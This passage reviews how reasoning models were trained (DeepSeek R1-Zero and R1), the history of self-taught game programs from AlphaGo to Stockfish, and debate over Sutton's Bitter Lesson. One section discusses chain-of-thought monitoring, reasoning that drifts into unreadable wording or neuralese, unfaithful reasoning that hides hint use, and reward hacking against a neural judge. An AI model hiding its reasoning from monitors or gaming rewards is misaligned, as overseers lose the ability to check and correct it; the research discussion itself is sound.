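Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and wrong ones have an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

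During 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the human competitors' average. On the hardest level of another collection of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

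The reasoning also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, and the model increasingly went back over its own work. DeepSeek's researchers describe an "aha moment" when the use of "wait" suddenly increased. But the sharpest rise came after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, which it says caused both length and accuracy to jump. The model may have learned to check its work on its own, but the higher limit probably helped make the habit more common.

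### The cost of readable reasoning

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. The base model's training text was mostly in those two languages, and the reward did not penalize mixing them.

DeepSeek reintroduced human preferences to make a model that people would want to use. The team collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. Another language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. For an English question, a 200-word solution with 170 English words would earn 0.85. Further rounds of training on reasoning and general tasks produced the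 released model, R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the rewritten examples | After the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, mathematics (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
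| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions, and slightly better on the AIME. It was worse on graduate-level science and on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition. This could mean that human-style reasoning hurts performance in the sciences, but the two models also differ in training data, training length and maximum answer length.

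To isolate the effect of the language reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the reasoning stayed in one language, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. Keeping the reasoning in one language therefore had little effect on performance, at least in a small model. But the reward only counts words in the right language, so a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

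R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I" because it was trained on examples rewritten that way. DeepSeek's researchers caution that such vivid reasoning mostly reflects their own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### What people still supplied

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human reasoning examples, but its base model had already learned from many. The base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may also have learned indirectly from those models. DeepSeek says that this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

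Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. *TRACE* (2026) summarises the dispute. Some experiments suggest it mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning the model could already produce, while others suggest longer training extends what the model can do. Some models have even improved when the rewards were spurious, which is hard to explain if models learn to reason from the rewards.

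People also supplied the tasks, which included 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions and 17,000 programming problems. The team left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them. Another language model wrote many of the test cases for the programming problems, and the team kept those that known correct programs passed and faulty programs failed.

The answer checker mattered just as much. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning, because a model under long training tends to find answers that score well without being good. This happened in a later experiment, where scores from a network that rated helpfulness kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Unlike a board game, an essay has no rules that determine the result, so for tasks like essay writing DeepSeek used human-annotated examples and kept the reinforcement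 learning short.

### Whether reasoning stays readable

Readable reasoning gives people a way to check what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. One reason, suggested by R1-Zero, is that the wording of the reasoning can drift if only the final answer earns a reward.

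The best-known example of drift is OpenAI's o3, which is quoted in a LessWrong discussion under the post *the unintelligibility is ours* as writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Bronson Schoen, who studies models' reasoning at the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes similar habits. Words such as "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more common during training. Schoen estimates that they have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and that nobody can tell what they mean the rest of the time. "Craft" seems to have come to mean turning private reasoning into an answer for the user.

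Language mixing has also reappeared. According to Apollo figures quoted in the same LessWrong discussion, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. The share is still small, and the foreign words often made sense in context.

People in the discussion disagree about whether reinforcement learning normally makes a model's reasoning as strange as o3's. Some think that wording will drift unless developers prevent it. Others reply that o3 is an outlier, since models from several other companies reason in much more ordinary English. Some of those models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. But their developers may have trained them to write readable reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1, and outsiders usually can't tell. Training applied directly to reasoning can also make it less readable. One participant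 says that o3's repeated strings of odd words came mostly from safety training of this kind, and that the earlier reinforcement learning had caused a milder drift in meaning. The public evidence is too incomplete to settle the dispute, but it does show that more reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reasoning this strange.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) comes closer to a controlled study, which would be more useful than a collection of odd phrases. It tracks monitorability, meaning how faithfully and informatively a model's written reasoning reflects its computation, as several families of models train on problems with checkable answers. Monitorability sometimes improved early in training, but this depended heavily on the training data, and a model could get better at solving problems without its reasoning becoming more informative. Any improvement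 came mainly from models giving less varied answers and attending more to the question. The answers did not depend much more on the written steps.

Readable reasoning can therefore still mislead. *TRACE* cites experiments in which models gave the same answer after researchers cut short or corrupted their reasoning, and others in which models used a hint but mentioned it less than half the time. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, propose another test, based on whether weaker models can use the reasoning. This matters because developers often use a weaker model as the monitor.

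Some models may come to do more of their reasoning without words. A model that writes a chain of thought has to turn each intermediate result into text before using it in the next round, so people can follow along. Linch (2026), in *What is neuralese and why is it bad?*, calls this an accidental safety benefit. "Neuralese" is the nickname for reasoning that stays in the network's internal numbers. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) calls the technique "recurrent depth". In general, a network of this kind passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. The safety researcher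 Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. A recurrent model can still write out a chain of thought, but the text can leave out more of the reasoning as the model does more work between tokens.

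## Go and chess programs without human knowledge (2016 to 2026)

A program can check who won a board game as easily as it can check R1-Zero's answers. Tesauro used this to train TD-Gammon to play backgammon, but its strongest versions kept their hand-made features. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, first beat a leading Go professional with a program that relied heavily on human knowledge, then built a stronger one without most of that knowledge.

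### AlphaGo's human ingredients

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. No program can search every sequence of moves to the end in either game. Chess programs stopped searching early and scored the position with a formula, but researchers generally thought Go was too complex for this.

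AlphaGo used neural networks instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a policy network that suggests moves and a value network that estimates who will win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. But the complete program played better with the original network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, which gives the search more good options to explore, while self-play had trained the network to favour a single best move.

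The value network learned badly from the human games. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result, so the network memorised the results. Instead, the team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

Both networks received the board as a stack of grids, or planes. The policy network had 48 of them, and many were hand-made features. Some counted a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, because a group with none is captured. Others gave the number of stones a move would capture. Two planes dealt with ladders. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group on the next move, and the other extends the group to escape, so the chase zigzags across the board. The group is usually captured at the edge unless a friendly stone lies in its path. AlphaGo's developers wrote a small search that worked out how the ladder would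 end and put the result in the input.

The team measured how much these planes helped by training the same network with fewer of them. Each version then played against the full one, using AlphaGo's search.

| Planes | What the latest planes add | Human moves predicted (%) | Games won against the 48-plane version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stones | 47.6 | 15 |
| 12 | How recently each stone was played | 54.7 | 34 |
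| 20 | Liberties | 54.7 | 40 |
| 48 | Captures, ladders and other features | 55.4 | 50 |

In a controlled comparison, the hand-made planes, which encoded human concepts, raised prediction accuracy by less than a percentage point, but without them the program won only 34% of its games.

AlphaGo also relied on human knowledge in its *rollouts*, quick simulated games from the current position to the end. A linear model chose the moves using small local patterns and a few hand-made rules, with weights learned from human games. It matched human moves only 24.2% of the time but took 2 millionths of a second per move, compared with 3 thousandths for the policy network. AlphaGo averaged the rollout result with the value network's estimate. The program had an Elo rating of 2,890 with both, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone.

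AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 a larger version, AlphaGo Lee, won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### The AlphaGo Zero training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, hand-made feature planes or rollouts. Its input has 17 planes, which give each player's stones in the current position and the previous seven, and the colour to play. The program needs the history because the rules forbid repeating a position.

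A single network with weights θ takes a position s and computes (p, v) = f_θ(s). Here p gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing, and v estimates the result on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to +1, a certain win. Training starts from random weights and repeats these steps:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. A simulation repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + kP√T / (1 + N), where Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, T is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. On reaching a new position, the program asks the network for p and v, then updates the averages along the path.
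2. The program calculates π, each move's share of the simulations, and uses it to choose what to play. Early in the game it picks moves at random in these proportions, and later it plays the most-tried move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 in positions where the winner was to move and −1 in the others. The program stores s, π and z for every position.
4. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
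5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

The formula in the first step balances moves that have done well against moves the program has hardly tried. With k = 1 and 100 simulations, a move with a probability of 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 × 10 / 2 = 1.0 if the program has tried it once, but only 0.2 × 10 / 20 = 0.1 after 19 tries.

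The loss in the fourth step is

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term penalises a wrong estimate of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's proportions, and the third keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. Suppose 1,200 simulations tried one move and 400 tried another, so π is 0.75 and 0.25. The network had given each move 0.5 and estimated v = 0.2, and the player went on to win. Leaving out the small third term, the loss is (1 − 0.2)² + 0.69 = 1.33. If training moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 and v to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.49 + 0.61 = 1.10.

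The loop works because the network plays much better with a search than without one. Training the network to match the search improves its suggestions, which makes the next search stronger. In the final version, the network alone was rated 3,055, and adding the search raised this to 5,185.

### The same network trained on human games

Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on the games from the internet server to find out what self-play contributed. This network predicted 60.4% of the human moves in its test set, a record at the time. On a separate collection of professional games, it predicted 54.3%, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

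In the paper's table, the self-taught network predicted who won the professional games better than the human-trained network did, with an average squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. The paper's text states the opposite.

The two players had the same network design, but they differed in more than the source of their games. Self-play produced 4.9 million games in three days, about thirty times as many as AlphaGo's human collection. It also gave the network more information about each position, because π scores every move, while a human game records only the move played. The experiment shows that self-play is a better way to learn Go than imitating strong amateurs, but it doesn't show whether human games would hurt a program that went on to train by self-play.

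### How much came from the architecture

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. A second version with a network twice as deep trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

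AlphaGo Zero, which beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, also had a better network. AlphaGo Lee used separate policy and value networks with ordinary convolutional layers. AlphaGo Zero combined the two networks into one and used the residual design from the ResNet image classifier, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. To measure the effect of these changes, the team trained four networks on the same self-play games. The residual design added over 600 Elo, and combining the networks added about another 600.

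| Program | Human games | Hand-made inputs and rollouts | Network | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Yes | Two, convolutional | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Yes | Two, convolutional | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | Yes | One, residual | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | No | One, residual | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The two architecture changes would account for about 1,200 of those points if their effects carried over, but they may not, since the team measured them in a different test. Master is better evidence. It had AlphaGo Zero's architecture, training method and search, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features and rollouts, and it was still 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

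The best estimate of the gain from removing human knowledge is therefore the 327-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero. A lead of that size means winning about 87% of games, which fits the 89–11 result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human knowledge, because the team removed the human games, the features and the rollouts all at once, and the two programs may not have trained for equally long. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the new method was stronger because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The ratings support the weaker claim that human knowledge had become unnecessary and that removing it probably helped somewhat, but that most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from other changes.

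### The knowledge that remained

Silver and colleagues listed the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still used. The program had the complete rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game, and used them to simulate moves during its search. Its developers gave it the board as a 19-by-19 grid and designed the network to match. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play, they also trained the network on rotated and reflected copies of each position. They represented every position from the point of view of the player to move, because the two colours follow almost the same rules. The network design came from image recognition, and an automatic procedure tuned the search settings.

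AlphaGo Zero left out a rule that all earlier programs had used, a ban on filling in one's own eyes. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group with two eyes is safe from capture. AlphaGo Zero had to learn that filling them is usually disastrous.

After three hours of training, the program played greedily for captures, like a beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups alive. It also found many *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later played previously unknown variations more often. As with the family-tree network, training produced human concepts, but here the evidence comes from the program's moves rather than from inside the network.

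Ladders were an exception. They are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A likely reason is that a ladder's outcome can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board. A person can follow the chase because every move is forced, but the network's filters each covered only a three-by-three area, so it had to combine information across many layers. AlphaGo's hand-made input planes had shown from the start whether a ladder would work.

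### KataGo and the return of hand-made inputs

AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could do without such features, but it used a great deal of computing power. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) described KataGo, a program designed to learn with far less. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but it takes some Go concepts as input.

Half of KataGo's 18 input planes are game-specific features. Three mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and four deal with ladders. The other two mark areas that are "pass-alive", meaning that a known algorithm can prove them safe even if their owner never plays there again. Besides predicting who will win, the network is trained to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of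 the board was responsible, but the ownership target locates the error in that corner.

KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 graphics processors, or 1.4 processor-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of the AlphaZero method, had used 2,000 of the same processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo beat ELF in three 400-game matches, winning 60% to 64% of the games in each. KataGo was therefore at least as strong as ELF after about a fiftieth of the computation.

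Most of that saving came from changes that did not use Go knowledge. Wu tested each change by leaving it out of a shorter run of about two days, then estimated how much longer the full version would have taken at the slower pace.

| Left out | Elo after about two days | Extra training time (factor) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Long searches on some moves, short ones on the rest | 1,242 | 1.37 |
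| Forced tries of unlikely moves, removed again from the training target | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Game-specific inputs and two endgame shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

The speed-ups from the four general techniques multiply to about 3.6, and those from the two Go-specific techniques to about 2.6. All six multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short runs understate the benefit, because several techniques became more useful as training went on, and that differences in software explain some of the remaining gap.

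Removing the game-specific inputs lowered the program's rating by 161 points, so it would win about 28% of games against the full version. This is nearly a controlled comparison, although the same run also switched off the two shortcuts, which only speed up the end of a game. It measures how fast a program learns, not whether the inputs raise the level it finally reaches. Convolution similarly helped image networks learn faster. Wu concluded that AlphaZero succeeds without such features but is "far from obsoleting them".

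Ladder inputs are also an unusually easy kind of knowledge to restore. A short program can calculate a ladder's outcome exactly, so the input doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which ladders are worth playing. Features that encode a player's judgement are riskier, because the judgement may be wrong. Neither approach eliminated blind spots, which people later exploited to beat strong Go programs.

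### AlphaZero

In December 2017, DeepMind applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, AlphaZero. Chess suits the network less well than Go does because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, so a pattern is less likely to mean the same thing everywhere on the board. The team stopped using rotated and reflected positions, even for Go, and used nearly identical settings for all three games.

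AlphaZero trained separately for each game, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate self-play games. In chess, it surpassed Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played 100 games against each of three opponents, at one minute per move.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
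| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60 | – | 40 |

Silver and colleagues also had AlphaZero play Stockfish from each of the 12 most popular human openings. AlphaZero won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24. It had discovered all 12 openings during self-play. Researchers later found familiar chess concepts inside its network.

The match compared two complete systems, so it could not isolate the effect of human knowledge. Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second on ordinary processors, using alpha-beta search, which skips moves that it can prove will not affect the choice. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second on four specialised chips, using a different search and a far larger evaluation function. Its win shows that a self-taught network could beat a program built on decades of expert work, but does not show whether Stockfish lost because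 of its expert formula or for some other reason.

### Stockfish replaces its formula

Stockfish's own developers came closer to answering that question. Volunteers maintain the free program and accept a change only after testing it over thousands of games on a shared system called Fishtest. Until 2020, Stockfish scored positions with a much-refined version of Samuel's weighted sum, which the project now calls its classical evaluation. Its terms represented named chess concepts such as passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn in the way), space and king safety. Experts wrote the terms, and the volunteers tuned them on Fishtest.

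In August 2020, the Stockfish project announced a small neural network as an alternative to its hand-written evaluation. The design, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), came from shogi. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, each input in the first version stands for a king's square, a kind of piece and that piece's square, which makes 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs, of which at most 30 are on at a time. When a piece other than a king moves, one input turns off and another turns on. The program keeps the first layer's totals from the previous position, subtracts the weights of the old input and adds those of the new one. A network the size of AlphaZero's would be far too slow for a search that examines millions of positions per second, but this one runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

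The network had no terms for king safety or passed pawns, but human concepts still reached it through its training targets. These were scores that the existing engine had given to millions of positions, using the classical formula and a moderately deep search. The network could still outdo the formula because the search made each score reflect the next several moves, and the network learned to estimate that score directly.

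The first tests were almost ideal because both sides used the same program and search and differed only in how they scored positions. Scoring with the network added 93 Elo in 60,000 fast games and 89 Elo in 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads. Both sides had equal time, so these figures include the effect of any speed lost by using the network.

For a while Stockfish applied the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the formula when one side was far ahead. *Stockfish NNUE* credits this combination with another 20 Elo because the formula was faster. The network was at first trained mainly on the formula's evaluations, but the Chess Programming Wiki reports that by Stockfish 14, in 2021, it was being trained on billions of positions supplied by Leela Chess Zero, an open project that follows AlphaZero's method.

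The developers removed the classical evaluation in the summer of 2023. According to their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they had kept the formula through five releases in the hope that it might provide new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but this "did not materialize". The formula made up about a quarter of the program's code, and by the end it was used only to score positions that were already nearly decided. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo. Some players objected because they had used its separate terms to understand a position.

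Stockfish dropped the formula in version 16.1, according to the project's own notes. The Chess Programming Wiki instead gives Stockfish 16, which came out on 30 June 2023, but a forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), dates the change to the development version of 11 July, after that release. Version 16.1 also introduced a second, smaller network to quickly score decided positions, as the formula had done.

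The formula was about 250 Elo weaker than the network by the time the developers removed it, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. A program 250 points weaker would score about 19% against the stronger one. The gap had been about 90 points in 2020, and it grew partly because the developers kept improving the network while leaving the formula unchanged. The 90-point gap is therefore the fairer measure of how the two methods compared when people were still working on both.

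### Chess engines in 2026

Stockfish was still the strongest chess program in 2026. In April it won Season 29 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest for such programs, beating a newer program, Reckless, 59–41 in the final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* counts this as its twelfth season title in a row. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that it beat Leela Chess Zero 57.5–42.5 in the previous final. Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100 in each of the six finals it lost from Season 23 to Season 28, according to a contributor to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026).

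AlphaZero's approach has therefore not fully replaced other approaches in chess, although Stockfish has adopted much of it. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. People still design most of Stockfish's search, and its small network can score positions much faster than Leela's large one.

People have also started giving the network concepts as inputs again. For Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, the developers added "threat inputs". Each input represents a pair of pieces, the first of which attacks the square the second stands on (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). In one test of 73,728 games, the new network was about 14 Elo stronger than the old one. In April 2026, anematode (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*) added inputs for a pawn blocked by another pawn. Stockfish 19 removed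 some redundant threat inputs and added others for pairs of pawns.

Attacks and blocked pawns are ordinary chess concepts, and the old formula used many like them. Now a program uses the rules to compute which pieces attack which, and training, rather than a person, determines how much an attack is worth. These inputs probably help for the same reason that ladder inputs helped KataGo. A large network has enough layers to compute such relations itself, but Stockfish's network must stay small enough to score millions of positions per second.

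## Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" and the replies to it (2019 to 2026)

Richard Sutton drew a general rule for AI research from four cases, chess, Go, speech and vision, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His rule is that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem, and "by a large margin". Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on reinforcement learning. The essay is two pages long, and people in the field still argue about what it implies.

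### History, explanation and advice

Sutton starts from four observations. Researchers often try to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. But in the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search and learning.

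His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, in which case adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. In an August 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months, or increases about 100-fold in ten years. KataGo's Go-specific techniques sped up its training by a factor of about 2.6. At Sutton's rate, cheaper computation would give the same speed-up in about two years.

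But cheaper computation helps both kinds of program. If the Go-specific techniques always made training 2.6 times as fast, a program that had them would always stay ahead. The explanation therefore works only if built-in knowledge also becomes less useful or gets in the way as computation grows. Sutton gives three reasons to expect this: time spent on one approach is taken from the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. The first two are about researchers, so a controlled comparison of programs could detect only the third.

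Sutton's advice goes further than the history he recounts. He thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only methods that can discover such things. Yet he credits the success of modern image networks partly to convolution, which builds in a symmetry. The Vision Transformer later succeeded without most of the convolution, which supports his advice, though that network kept some built-in structure.

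### Whether the historical cases are fair

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did rely on search. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who published notes on Sutton's essay, puts its peak speed at about 200 million positions per second, on custom-built chips. But it scored those positions with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature concerned rooks, which are stronger on a file (a column of squares) without pawns in the way. If a pawn on the file could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an unblocked file. Nielsen quotes the designers' judgement that this feature was critical in the second game of the match.

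Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in Deep Blue. Its win is good evidence that fast search beats attempts to imitate how people choose moves, but not that learned features beat hand-made ones, because Deep Blue's features were hand-made. Evidence for learned features came only with AlphaZero in 2017, and cleaner evidence came from Stockfish's tests of its neural network in 2020.

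That delay matters because, as Nielsen complains, "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project. In chess, though, the strongest programs relied on hand-made features for two decades after Deep Blue. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that a program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If he is right, anyone trying to build a winning chess program that year was right to use hand-made features.

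The history of speech recognition is also more complicated than Sutton's account, since Harpy, the program with the best published results in the ARPA project, relied on a hand-made grammar. IBM's language model gained nothing from parts of speech, which contradicts Sutton's claim that building in knowledge always helps in the short term.

Some critics accept the four cases but think Sutton chose a favourable set. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. This objection is weaker now, because language models answer open-ended questions without hand-written rules of common sense. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that he had been surprised by how well neural networks handled language, and that general methods had "just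 totally won".

Nielsen's version of the objection is harder to answer. Nobody uses deep learning to build a pocket calculator or an operating system, and human mathematical ideas have contributed far more to factoring large numbers than faster computers have. Replying that these problems aren't AI makes the lesson true by definition if "AI" means the problems that resist hand-written solutions. The lesson would then mainly cover tasks like checkers, where Samuel found that even the best players could not put most of their knowledge into words.

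The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two later studies that looked beyond Sutton's own examples. One examined 20 years of papers from the vision conference CVPR and found that the field had strongly followed the lesson's principles. This shows what researchers chose to do, which is weaker evidence for the lesson than a test of whether it worked. The other study compared ways of improving a family of reinforcement learning programs and found that general methods for stabilising training did much better than techniques specific to reinforcement learning. This tests general methods against specialised ones, but the specialised ones were ideas about learning algorithms, not human concepts about a task.

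### Brooks on where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only shifted their work to designing the network and its training procedure, and to collecting and labelling the data. His example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which one network read as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. An engineer could add a stage that corrects for lighting, or people could assemble a huge training set to teach the network the same thing, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge.

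Sutton replies that he never objected to network design. In the Sequoia interview he said AI does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) similarly argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself account for recent progress, and rejects the popular reading of Sutton's essay as "scale is all you need". AlexNet fits this view, since it needed new ways to prevent overfitting as well as faster processors. On data, Sutton now sounds much like Brooks, complaining that developers depend on people to supply it.

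Brooks also predicted that training would take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image. That looks wrong so far, because the largest Vision Transformer took less computation to train than the convolutional network it beat, though it needed an enormous collection of images. According to the blog post *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson*, the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann predicts that networks will replace even the standard geometry for describing a camera's position and direction.

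Brooks also cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one year to 20. At that rate, computation would grow by a factor of only 1.4 in a decade, instead of Sutton's 100. Nielsen also expects a slowdown, but guesses that computation per dollar could still grow a millionfold over the next few decades, through specialised chips and circuits stacked in layers. Larger budgets would also allow more computation, but would not make each calculation cheaper. Brooks wanted researchers to count all the costs, including electricity. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

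### Too little data, or knowledge too good to leave out

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 that a program can do without human assumptions when it has plenty of data, but needs them to fill the gaps when it has too little. A Go program can generate millions of games from the rules, but a hospital studying a rare disease has a limited number of patients, however cheap computers become.

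The physicist Kyle Cranmer, who speaks of a "Bittersweet Lesson", points to problems where researchers could never collect the data they lack. Nielsen quotes him on lattice field theory, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact by dividing space and time into a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there but works when researchers build in the theory's symmetries. He says learning without them seems to take much more data, perhaps exponentially more.

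A simplified example shows where an exponential could come from. In many of these theories, a physicist can change the description separately at every point of the grid without changing the physics. With only two choices per point, a 16 × 16 grid has more than 10⁷⁶ descriptions of the same state. A network with this symmetry built in treats them all as the same, while a network without it has to learn to do so from examples.

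Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen also quotes, concludes that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems the best of the proposed limits. A symmetry of a physical theory is exact, so more data will not show it to be a poor approximation, whereas an expert's formula for king safety in chess is a guess that training can improve. Sutton's essay lists symmetries among the things not to build in. His general reply is that prior knowledge is harmless in principle but harmful in practice, which does not address cases where the problem is unsolvable without it.

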